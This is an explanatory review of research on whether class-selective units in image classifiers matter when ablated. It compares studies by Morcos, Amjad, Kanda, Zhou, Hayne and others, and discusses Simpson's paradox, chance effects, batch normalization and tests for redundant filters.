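Once every unit has a selectivity score and an ablation score, a researcher can check whether the two rise together. Morcos and colleagues did this in 2018 and knew of no earlier study that had. They concluded that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much accuracy the network loses without it. Later studies have reported both positive and negative links. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers removed units and whether they compared units in different layers.

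### What Morcos and colleagues found

Morcos and colleagues used three kinds of network, all with ReLU units. The simplest was fully connected, so every unit took input from every unit in the previous layer. It learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with 64 to 512 filters per layer. The third was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. Both convolutional networks used batch normalization. The researchers set the output of one unit at a time to zero and measured the change in loss on test images.

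They compared these changes with the class selectivity index using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if removing a more selective unit always does more damage, −1 if it always does less, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Network | All layers together | Each layer separately |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Correlation of 0.095 | Not reported |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Correlation of −0.428 | Negative mostly in early layers, no link in later ones |
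| ResNet, ImageNet | Selective maps no more important than others | No link in later layers |

A correlation of 0.095 means that a unit's rank in selectivity accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in its rank by damage caused when ablated. Many highly selective units in the MNIST network had almost no effect when ablated. For CIFAR-10, selectivity accounts for about 18 percent of the variation, but removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage.

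Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, which gives higher scores to units that carry information about several classes. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of a unit's importance in general, although the two seemed somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

They also compared the index with the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which earlier work on pruning had found to predict the filter's importance. They reasoned that if selectivity also predicted importance, the index and the sum should correlate. They found no correlation on ImageNet and a negative one on CIFAR-10. These results don't rule out a link between selectivity and importance, because two uncorrelated quantities can both predict a third. If damage were the sum of weight size and selectivity, and the two varied independently and by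 the same amount, each would have a correlation of 0.71 with damage and 0 with the other.

### The suggestion that selectivity does harm

Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. They based this mainly on experiments on memorization and batch normalization.

A network that memorizes its training images has to store each label separately, whereas one that has found a general pattern can use it for many images. Morcos and colleagues therefore expected a memorizing network to use more of its capacity, so that removing a random unit would be more likely to damage it. To force networks to memorize, they shuffled some or all of the training labels. These networks still fit their training images almost perfectly, but when units were removed in random order, they lost accuracy on those images after considerably fewer removals than networks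 trained on the true labels. Adding random noise to all the units had a similar effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Morcos and colleagues also found the pattern without shuffled labels. They trained 200 networks with the same layout on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In an MNIST network, robustness to ablation began to fall when test loss began to diverge from training loss, a sign that the network was starting to memorize.

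Networks with batch normalization also withstood ablation better than networks without it, and their feature maps were less selective. Batch normalization usually improves performance, and networks that do well on new images depend less on single units. From these findings, Morcos and colleagues reasoned that selective units might be a disadvantage.

The evidence for this last step is weak. The memorization experiments removed units at random, so they measured how much a network depends on its units, whether selective or not. Batch normalization changes many other things about training, and the drop in selectivity may be a side effect that does neither good nor harm. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 shows that selective maps tended to matter less than others, but a map is harmful only if the network does better without it. Morcos and colleagues wrote that further work was needed to establish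 whether selectivity helps or harms.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for the general public, Morcos and Barrett (2018) made only the safer claim that "cat neurons", which respond just to images of cats, were no more important than neurons with a confusing mixture of responses.

### How selectivity and damage change with depth

Pooling a network's layers can distort the comparison because selectivity and the damage from ablation both change with depth. Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity rose from early to late layers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while in all three networks ablation did more damage in early layers than in later ones. Early layers detect general features such as edges, which later layers combine into patterns more specific to a class, so damage to an early filter can affect all the later patterns that depend on it.

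The rise in selectivity with depth depends partly on the measure. An early filter with a mean activation of 10 for its best class and 8 for the others has an index of 0.11. A late filter with means of 1 and 0.1 has an index of 0.82. But the plain difference between the means is 2 for the early filter and 0.9 for the late one. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) used a measure based on the plain difference and described early units as typically more selective.

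When two groups differ this much, pooling them can reverse a relationship that holds within each. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose a network has two layers with three units each:

| Layer | Selectivity of its units | Damage when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, damage rises by the same amount with each step up in selectivity, so the correlation is +1. Across all six units, selectivity averages 0.45 and damage averages 4. The early units have below-average selectivity and above-average damage, and the late units have the reverse. Multiplying each unit's two deviations from these averages and adding up the products gives −2.6. The squared deviations sum to 0.415 for selectivity and 28 for damage, so the correlation is −2.6 / √(0.415 × 28) = −0.76. The rank correlation, which Morcos and colleagues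 used, is −0.54.

Cumulative ablation has the same problem. Removing the three least selective units of this network removes the whole early layer, so nothing can reach the late one. This does not show that low selectivity makes a unit important, because the least selective unit in each layer is also the least important.

### Layer-by-layer ablation in fully connected networks

Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST had two hidden layers of 100 units, and those for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers of 250 or 500 units. For each setting, they averaged the results over 50 networks, or 35 for CIFAR-10. They ranked the units by mutual information with the class or by Kullback-Leibler selectivity, ablated them cumulatively by setting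 their outputs to zero, and recorded the classification error on test images.

They first ranked all the units of an MNIST network together by mutual information. Removing the lowest-ranked units did *more* damage than removing units at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout. In the dropout networks, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit, so almost all of the first layer was removed before any of the second. Ranking the units together by Kullback-Leibler selectivity did slightly better than random removal on MNIST and no better on FashionMNIST.

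Ranking the units within each layer gave a different result. In the first hidden layer of the FashionMNIST networks, removing the units ranked lowest on either measure did less damage than random removal, and removing the highest-ranked units did more. In the second layer, removing the units ranked highest on either measure again did the most damage. Unlike in the first layer, removing the units with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity also did more damage than random removal. The results were broadly similar on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

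Inactive units account for some of the positive link between selectivity and importance on CIFAR-10. Only about 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others made almost no difference. A unit that never activates carries no information, and removing it changes nothing, so inactive units produce a positive link even if selectivity makes no difference among the active ones. Inactivity cannot explain the result for the second FashionMNIST layer, where the units varied their output and carried information, but the ranking still identified the ones whose removal did the most damage.

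Redundancy makes the link harder to see. In the fourth layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the 100 highest-ranked units were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify. Amjad and colleagues point out that deeper layers are likely to be more redundant. A layer can't contain more information about the class than the layer before it, which is its only source. If each unit in the deeper layer still carries more information on its own, their information must overlap more.

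The positive link was very weak in networks with sigmoid units, an older type whose output always lies between 0 and 1. In networks trained with batch normalization, the results were inconclusive, and selective removal had little effect on accuracy.

### Deleting selective units in AlexNet and VGG-19

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) found a negative link even within single layers. They studied AlexNet and VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, concentrating on the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. They removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias (a constant added to its input) to zero, and recorded the percentage change in loss.

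In fc6, the correlation between the class selectivity index and the increase in loss was −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19. In fc7, it was only −0.09 and −0.10. A second measure, based on how few images activate a unit, gave similar figures. The correlation was also negative in every convolutional layer except one in AlexNet and two in VGG-19. These correlations were calculated within layers, so differences between layers cannot have caused them.

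Removing some selective units even improved performance. In fc6 of AlexNet, for example, removing a unit with an index of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051 percent, while removing a less selective unit, with an index of 0.71, raised it by 0.293 percent. Only about 29 percent of the units in that layer with above-median selectivity (597 units) lowered the loss when removed. These units generally helped the network recognise their own category but slightly hurt its performance on others.

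The method has two limitations. Kanda and colleagues used only 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images, choosing the five in each category that the network recognised best. The loss on such easy images is already small, so the percentages are changes in a small number. They also used the same images to identify the harmful units and to describe their effects. A unit that appears slightly harmful on five images per category might be slightly helpful on another five. Testing the chosen units on separate images would show how many are reliably harmful.

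A second experiment is evidence against the idea that selective units are simply harmful. Kanda and colleagues removed many units from a layer at once, leaving 1,000, and varied the share of the remaining units that were selective. Top-5 accuracy was highest with a mixture, and lower when all or none of the remaining units were selective. If selective units only did harm, accuracy should have been highest with none.

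### Why the studies disagree

| | Morcos and colleagues | Amjad and colleagues | Kanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | One fully connected, two convolutional | Fully connected | Convolutional with fully connected final layers |
| Batch normalization | In the convolutional networks | In some networks | None |
| Measures | Class selectivity index, mutual information | Kullback-Leibler selectivity, mutual information | Class selectivity index, share of images that activate the unit |
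| Ablation | One unit at a time | Cumulative | One at a time, then large groups |
| Damage | Loss | Classification error | Loss, then top-5 accuracy for groups |
| Link within a layer | Negative in early layers, none in later ones | Positive with ReLU and no batch normalization | Negative in most layers |

Amjad and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox resolves the apparent conflict with Morcos and colleagues. The paradox explains why their own pooled and layer-by-layer results differ, but it cannot fully explain the conflict for the convolutional networks, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately. If pooling had hidden a positive link, it should have appeared in those results. Instead, they found a negative link in early layers and none in later ones.

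The explanation is more promising for their MNIST network, which is the one most like the networks of Amjad and colleagues. They reported only a pooled correlation for it, and that value of 0.095 could hide a clear positive link within each layer.

Batch normalization may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Both convolutional networks in the 2018 study used it, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear link in networks that did. But Kanda and colleagues found a negative link in AlexNet and VGG-19, which do not use it, so there must be other reasons.

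One possible explanation is the number of units removed. Amjad and colleagues chose cumulative ablation because redundancy can hide a unit's importance when it is removed alone, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the same point in *Selectivity considered harmful*. The group experiment in AlexNet and VGG-19 fits this explanation, since selective units that seemed dispensable one by one were useful as part of a mixture. However, it compared only the more selective half of the units with the less selective half, so it does not show whether damage rises steadily with selectivity.

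The number of classes may matter too. Removing a ReLU unit by fixing its output at zero changes nothing when the output is already zero, so removing a unit that responds to a single class can affect only the images that activate it. Suppose removing such a unit raises the loss by 0.5 on images of its class. With a thousand equally common classes, the average loss rises by 0.0005. Now suppose a broad unit is active for half the classes, and removing it raises the loss on each of their images by only 0.01. The average loss then rises by 0.005, ten times as much. With ten equally common classes, the order reverses, because removing the selective unit raises the average loss by 0.05 and removing the broad one still raises it by 0.005.

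This arithmetic would help explain a negative link on ImageNet and a positive one on the ten-class data sets that Amjad and colleagues used. It does not explain the negative link that Morcos and colleagues found in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network, because CIFAR-10 also has ten classes. Zhou and colleagues focused on damage to single classes in their reply to the 2018 study.

None of these three studies separated selectivity from activation magnitude. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) suggested that if selectivity does not predict a filter's importance, the magnitude of its feature map may be decisive. They noted that the size of a filter's weights was one of the best predictors in work on pruning. Hayne and colleagues tested selectivity and magnitude together by ablating groups of units within each layer of four convolutional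 networks. Removing groups that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. Removing selective but weakly active groups often did little, so a comparison based on selectivity alone averages strong and weak effects. However, they measured damage to one class at a time, so their result does not directly explain the correlations with overall loss.

An experiment could settle more of the disagreement by testing the same convolutional networks with and without batch normalization. It would leave out inactive filters, rank the rest within each layer by both the class selectivity index and mutual information, and ablate them one at a time and cumulatively. It would also compare filters of similar activation magnitude. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that class selectivity alone does not reliably predict a unit's importance to overall accuracy, and that even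 the direction of the link varies between networks.

### Orientation selectivity in early layers

The results above concern selectivity for classes, and Morcos and colleagues stated that they had not examined selectivity for simpler features. Ukita (2018) examined selectivity for the angle of lines and edges in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the study found that convolutional networks with more orientation-selective units tended to do better on new images, and that ablating highly orientation-selective units lowered accuracy more than ablating units with little orientation selectivity.

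According to Amjad and colleagues, Ukita found orientation-selective filters at various depths, but it was only in the early layers that removing them did more harm than removing unselective ones. Removing filters from deeper layers had little overall effect.

This result is compatible with the negative link that Morcos and colleagues found in early layers. Vertical edges occur in pictures of cars, ships and horses, so a filter that responds only to vertical edges can have an orientation index near 1 and a class selectivity index near 0. If the network needs such edges to recognise many classes, removing the filter will greatly reduce accuracy despite its low class selectivity.

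The two studies did not score the same filters on both measures, so this interpretation is plausible but unconfirmed. A researcher could check it by computing both indices for every early filter in one network and comparing each index with the damage from ablating that filter.

### Studies from 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly repeated Morcos and colleagues' comparison of whole filters' class selectivity with their effect on overall loss. Researchers still cite the 2018 result as the standard one. Chen and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that interpretable units are no more important than others, but they ablated single weights and did not measure class selectivity, so their study does not test it.

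*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) studied a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The researchers identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise found in radar images. Restoring these neurons' activations did not improve the network's reconstruction of noisy images. As in the 2018 finding, a neuron's selectivity did not make it an effective point of intervention, but the task, the kind of selectivity and the intervention were all different.

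The other experiment suggests the opposite. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model, including a set of 26 shared by classical music and jazz and a set of 22 shared by angry and happy speech. Switching off the second set lowered accuracy on angry and happy speech, with only minor changes for other emotions. Removing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. Because the experiment removed groups of neurons and measured accuracy on the classes those neurons favoured, it was more likely to find an effect than a study that removes one unit and averages over all classes.

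## Comparing selectivity with accuracy on single classes

Removing a unit that only a few classes depend on has little effect on accuracy averaged over hundreds of classes. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the ablation experiments and measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. They confirmed that selective units matter little to overall accuracy, but found that removing one often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. Later researchers found similarly concentrated losses after removing groups of units that respond to faces, scenes or particular kinds of sound. It is less clear how well a unit's selectivity predicts these losses.

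### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They disabled one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero, then tested the network on validation images, 200 per class for Places and 50 per class for ImageNet.

One conv5 unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responds most strongly to pictures of beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms.

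These figures are compatible because every class has the same number of images and so has a weight of 1/365 in the overall accuracy. A fall of 23 points in one class lowers the overall accuracy by 23 ÷ 365, or 0.06 points, and a fall of 15 points lowers it by 0.04. Together, the two classes account for about half of the overall loss.

Other units had similar effects. Removing one that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Each removal also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, but these had no obvious connection with what the unit detected.

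### Two opposite links with selectivity

Zhou and colleagues compared several attributes of each unit in the Places AlexNet with two kinds of damage: the overall loss of accuracy and the loss in the unit's worst-hit class. They describe the links between selectivity and the two losses as positive and negative respectively, apparently because they recorded a loss of accuracy as a negative number. In terms of damage, the results were:

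| Units with | Overall damage | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Higher class selectivity | Less | More |
| Higher correlation with a predicted class | Less | More |
| A closer match to a visual concept | Less | More, but a weaker link |
| Larger weights | More | More |

Higher selectivity can go with less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. Suppose removing a narrow unit lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of two classes and leaves the other 363 unchanged. Overall accuracy then falls by 40 ÷ 365, or 0.11 points. If removing a broad unit lowers accuracy by 1 point on every class, overall accuracy falls by 1 point. Removing the broad unit therefore does about nine times as much damage overall, but removing the narrow one does 20 times as much damage to the worst-hit class.

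The finding is therefore consistent with the weak or negative links between selectivity and overall accuracy that Morcos and colleagues reported. But it undermines their suggestion that studying highly selective units may be misleading, because such a unit can be essential to a few classes.

However, Zhou and colleagues pooled all the units in the network, which weakens the comparison. Selectivity and damage both change with depth, so differences between layers could explain part of either link. The results for single units, such as the bed unit, do not have this problem.

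### How much of the largest drop is chance

The drop in the worst-hit class is the largest of 365, so it is partly due to chance. Suppose removing a unit has no systematic effect on any class, but turns 2 percent of answers from right to wrong and another 2 percent from wrong to right. In a Places class with 200 images, that is an average of four images each way. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √8, or 2.8 images, which is 1.4 percentage points. The largest of 365 such differences will typically be about 4 points. In ImageNet, with 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, it will be about 10 points. If 5 percent of answers change each way, the largest difference will be about 7 points in Places and 15 in ImageNet.

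Chance therefore cannot explain drops of 23 or 50 points in Places. It probably does inflate the smaller drops, and a 10-point drop in a single ImageNet class means little without further evidence. The gains in accuracy offer a rough check. Chance should produce large gains about as often as large drops, but Zhou and colleagues describe the gains as slight. The classes with the largest drops also fit what the units detect, which we would not expect if the drops were due to chance.

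Zhou and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed random directions instead of units. They mixed a layer's units with a random rotation, as in the Network Dissection experiment, then set one of the resulting combinations to zero and reversed the rotation. In conv5 of AlexNet and the last group of layers in ResNet18, removing a unit lowered accuracy on its worst-hit class more than removing a random combination did.

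The control addresses most of the objection, because both sets of results are the largest of many noisy drops. The chance drops may still be somewhat larger for real units, because removing them had a slightly larger effect on overall accuracy and so may have changed more answers. But in the 2 percent example, doubling the number of changed answers would raise the largest chance drop only from about 4 points to 6, so this difference is unlikely to explain the biggest effects.

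A more direct solution is to choose filters on one set of images and measure the damage on another. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this with a VGG-16 trained on Places. They ranked the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a class in the training images, then removed the top filters together and tested the network on validation images.

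They measured balanced accuracy at telling one class from all the others, for which chance is 50 percent. For ski resorts, it fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent after they removed four filters, and to 53.5 percent after they removed 20. If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, it recognised about 63 percent of them before any filters were removed and about 7 percent after it lost 20. Removing the 20 filters lowered ordinary accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.

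The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class left balanced accuracy at 53.0 percent on average. Removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points on average. These results rule out chance as the main explanation for class-specific damage, at least for small groups of filters.

Zhou and colleagues had also removed groups of conv5 units, using a greedy search that at each step added the unit whose removal further reduced accuracy on the chosen class the most. On average, class accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect. Average accuracy started at about 50 percent, so by then the network had lost most of its ability to recognise the class. These figures may be somewhat too high, since a greedy search can select units that look damaging partly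 by chance, but the results from VGG-16 suggest that the effect is real.

### Which class a unit matters to

A unit's selectivity might also indicate which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five AlexNets trained on Places from different random starting points. They trained a simple classifier to predict that class from a conv5 unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, using units from three of the networks, and tested it on units from the other two.

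It was right for 38.1 percent of the units, compared with 38.3 percent for class correlations and 38.7 percent for matches with visual concepts. Zhou and colleagues say that concept matches did best, but the gap between the best and worst scores is only three of the 512 conv5 units in the two AlexNets.

A random guess among 365 classes would be right 0.3 percent of the time, so selectivity clearly carries some information about a unit's role. A stricter baseline would always guess the class that most often loses the most accuracy, since some classes may be easy to damage no matter which unit one removes. Most predictions were wrong even when they used the whole selectivity profile.

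A 2021 University of Bristol thesis on selectivity in neural networks found only a weak association between a unit's selectivity for a class and its importance to that class. Units were rarely most important to the class for which they were most selective.

One reason may be that the damage depends on how far the correct class was ahead. Suppose a unit adds 2 points to the network's score for "bedroom" and 1 point to its score for "youth hostel". Bedrooms normally beat the next-best class by 3 points, and youth hostels by only 0.5. Without the unit, bedrooms still win by 1 point but youth hostels lose by 0.5, so accuracy falls only on youth hostels, even though the unit added more to the score for bedrooms.

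A class can also depend on units that are not selective for it. The four most important filters for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which all appear in many other scenes. Bau and colleagues listed the four most important filters for each of 365 classes, so each of the 512 filters appears on nearly three lists on average. Filters that appeared on more lists matched visual concepts more closely, while those important to only one class or none were harder to interpret. A filter can respond narrowly to one concept, such as snow, and still matter to several classes, which a score based only on the classes would miss.

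### Batch normalization and dropout

How much a class depends on a single unit also varies with how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and trained it on Places. Overall accuracy was similar to the original network's, but in every layer, removing a unit caused a smaller drop in accuracy on the class it affected most.

The researchers concluded that batch normalization spreads information about a class over more units. The ablation method might explain part of the difference, since a unit with zeroed weights can still send a constant signal when batch normalization follows. Repeating the test with the activations fixed at zero would show whether it does.

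Dropout had a stronger effect. In another version of the network, Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the conv5 units in each training batch. Removing a conv5 unit from the trained network reduced accuracy on any one class far less, and the layer had far fewer interpretable units, as measured by Network Dissection. Overall accuracy was 2 percent lower than in the original network.

But in conv4, the layer before, removing a unit did more damage to its worst-hit class than it had in the original network. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as compensation for the change in conv5. Someone who studied only one layer could therefore mistake a shift in dependence on single units from one layer to another for a change in the whole network.

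### Selectivity combined with activation strength

Hayne and colleagues investigated why removing selective units sometimes does so little damage. They grouped units by selectivity and activation strength, and predicted that the most selective groups would matter most. They tested this in four networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101), using 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for the others.

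For a given class, they plotted each unit's mean activation for that class against its mean activation for other classes. They then rotated the plot to get two measures, selectivity (the difference between the two means) and magnitude (the unit's average response to all images). They divided each layer's units into four equal groups by selectivity, then divided each of those into four equal groups by magnitude. Each cell of the resulting four-by-four grid held a sixteenth of the layer's units, which is 256 of the 4,096 neurons in AlexNet's fc6, for example.

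They set all the units in one cell to zero and recorded the rank deficit, which is the number of places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its answers. For example, a fall from first to fourth is a rank deficit of three.

In all four networks, removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage, usually far more than removing its neighbours. Removing other highly selective cells often had little effect. The size of the effect varied widely between classes. For bookcases, removing the most selective and active cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For juncos, a kind of small bird, removing a cell from any layer never lowered the rank by more than 60 places, and the most important cell was in the second fully connected layer.

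This pattern helps explain why selectivity alone predicts damage poorly. Suppose removing the most selective and most active of the 16 cells lowers the correct class by 80 places, and removing any other cell has no effect. The average drop is then 20 places per cell for the most selective quarter of the units and 0 for the other three quarters. Selectivity would account for only 20 percent of the variation in damage, and so would magnitude. The remaining 60 percent depends on the combination of the two.

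Selectivity here is the plain difference between two means, not the class selectivity index, so a unit that responds strongly to every class can count as highly selective and still have a low index. So the units that did the most damage may have only a modest index. Testing this would require calculating the index for the units in each cell.

Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the class from the activations in each cell. Probes did well on units that strongly preferred the class and on units that strongly preferred other classes, but removing the second kind had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. For example, a unit that is silent for juncos and active for most other birds helps a probe identify juncos, but setting it to zero on a picture of a junco changes nothing because it is already silent. A probe's success on a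 group of units therefore does not show that the network needs those units to recognise the class.

The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, other cells also did considerable damage, and in MobileNetV2 highly active cells mattered consistently. Hayne and colleagues suggest batch normalization as a possible cause, citing evidence from Zhou and colleagues that it spreads class information over more units. They list VGG16 among the networks that use it, but the standard version does not. Since AlexNet also lacks it and ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 have it, the explanation fits their results better than their description suggests. But the networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that batch normalization is responsible.

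Filters that are strongly active for a class are often selective for it too. *UnAct* (2026) describes a method for making a trained network forget a class by weakening the channels (another name for filters) that are most active for it. The method chooses channels without considering their activation for other classes. Even so, the stricter the activation threshold, the more selective the chosen channels were for that class. In a layer of 512 channels, the chosen channels' share of total activation was 4.38 times as large for the class to be forgotten as for the other classes. The ratio fell to 3.19 and then 2.54 on data sets with more classes, because more classes shared the same channels. The effects of removing a channel should therefore tend to be less specific to one class in networks that distinguish more classes.

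The 2026 study of an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, also selected neurons that were both selective and active. It discarded neurons that rarely activated, kept the 1 percent whose activity was most concentrated in a few classes, and from these chose the ones that activated most often for the target class. The 22 neurons whose removal lowered accuracy on angry and happy speech made up less than 0.1 percent of the model's 36,864 neurons.

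The music experiment was less clear. The model had classified every classical and jazz recording correctly, and the reported effect of switching off 26 neurons shared by these genres was to improve accuracy on country and pop. The researchers suggest that the model had made some of its mistakes by relying too heavily on these neurons. The data contain only about 100 recordings per genre, so the gain may involve just a few of them. The music result shows mainly that selective neurons can hurt other classes. Direct evidence that they help with their own classes comes from the speech experiment.

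### Units selective for faces, scenes and words

Neuroscientists have long studied brain areas that respond mainly to faces, scenes, bodies or written words, and some have looked for similar units in artificial networks. These categories are broader than most ImageNet classes. Researchers also usually remove the units in groups.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, studied a VGG-16 trained both to recognise individual faces and to classify objects. Although the network was not trained to keep the two tasks separate, it developed a distinct set of filters for faces. Removing these filters selectively impaired its face recognition.

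A network can develop such units without being trained on faces as a category. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without its labels. The network learned only to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. They used a separate set of pictures to find units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or words than to the other categories. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes on the network's final features.

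Removing all the face-selective units reduced accuracy most on several breeds of dog and on classes whose pictures often contain people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". Top-5 accuracy on the ten worst-hit classes fell by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the changes in accuracy on another, so picking the largest of many noisy drops cannot have inflated these figures.

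The classes that activated a group of units most strongly also tended to lose the most accuracy when the researchers removed those units. The correlation between a class's mean activation and its change in accuracy averaged −0.57 across the four groups, but was nearly zero for random groups of the same size. Removing only the top 1 percent of face-selective units in each layer still gave −0.54, so the result does not depend on removing a large part of the network.

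Prince and colleagues compared different classes for the same units, while Hayne and colleagues compared different units for the same class. Both found that strong activation went with greater damage. Prince and colleagues attribute this partly to the ReLU, which passes on only positive activations.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) extend the evidence for this finding to a much larger model, a transformer with 3 billion parameters that processes images, sound and text. They assigned its units to positions on a flat sheet and trained it further so that units with similar responses ended up close together. This produced clusters of units that responded most to faces, scenes and other categories.

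When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10 percent of face-selective units in the part of their model that processes images, the model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects changed little. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories left face identification almost intact. When they artificially activated 15 percent of the face-selective units, the model reported a face for nearly every image, whatever it showed. They had trained the model specifically to form clusters, so an ordinary network might not depend so heavily on such a compact group of units.

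Removing a group of filters shows that they matter together, but not that the most selective ones matter most. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) tested whether they do in the network trained on faces and objects. They ranked filters by each of four common measures of face selectivity, then compared each ranking with a ranking by how much damage removing the filter caused.

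The strongest rank correlation between selectivity and damage, in the last convolutional layer, was only 0.29 in size (reported as −0.29, probably because rank 1 stands for the most damaging filter), which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in rank. The index that produced it compares the average responses to faces and to other images, much like the class selectivity index. The three measures based on statistical differences between the responses agreed with one another but matched the damage even less well.

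Lado and Dobs also selected 96 filters with each measure and trained a classifier to identify 100 people from those filters' activations. All four selections worked about equally well, even though the measures ranked the filters differently. Many filters in the layer therefore seem to contain information about a person's identity, which may be why a filter's selectivity indicates so little about the damage from removing that filter alone.

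## Testing whether filters duplicate one another

Suppose two identical filters each add 3 to the score of the correct class, and a rival class scores 2. The correct class scores 6 with both filters, 3 with one and 0 with neither, so it loses only when both are removed. A researcher who removed one filter at a time and recorded accuracy would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Such duplication could explain why so many selective filters seem dispensable when ablated one at a time. It is also part of a broader hypothesis that redundant filters duplicate common features while important filters encode rare ones. Researchers have good evidence that networks contain redundant filters, but much less evidence about what those filters have in common.

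### Three tests for duplication

The test that takes the least computation is to correlate feature maps. The researcher runs the test images through the network, treats each position in each image as one observation, and correlates the activations of every pair of filters. A layer of 512 filters has 130,816 pairs. Ablating them one by one would take many runs, but a single run gives all their correlations.

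Correlating filters in pairs can miss a filter that duplicates a combination of several others. If filter C always equals A plus B, and A and B are independent and have equal variance, C's correlation with each is only 0.71. If C is the sum of ten such filters, its correlation with each is 0.32. Predicting each filter's activations from those of all the other filters in the layer would reveal both cases.

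The next test compares joint and single ablations. The researcher removes A, then B, then both, and checks whether the joint damage exceeds the sum of the two single damages. In the example at the start of this section, the result depends on the measure of damage:

| Filters removed | Score of the correct class | Answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Correct | 0.02 |
| Either one | 3 | Correct | 0.31 |
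| Both | 0 | Wrong | 2.13 |

Removing both filters raises the loss by 2.11, while the increases from removing each one alone add up to 0.59. But the score falls by 3 when either filter is removed and by 6 when both are, so the joint effect on the score equals the sum of the single effects, even though the filters are identical.

Extra joint damage also does not prove that two filters are copies. Suppose one filter detects wheels, another detects windows, and each adds 3 to the score for "car". On a photograph that shows both, the results are the same as in the table. When the wheels are out of view, however, the wheel filter does not respond, so it cannot make up for the loss of the window filter. Joint ablation shows that the network can work without either filter as long as the other remains, and correlation helps show whether the two respond to the same thing.

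Researchers disagree about which result indicates redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablations in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Removing two features of the same biological pathway together had 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. The paper interprets this shortfall as redundancy, because the additional features seem to contribute little new information. But a shortfall can also occur when the network needs both features. If a later unit responds only when features A and B are both active, removing either one silences it, so removing both has the same effect as removing one, which is half the sum.

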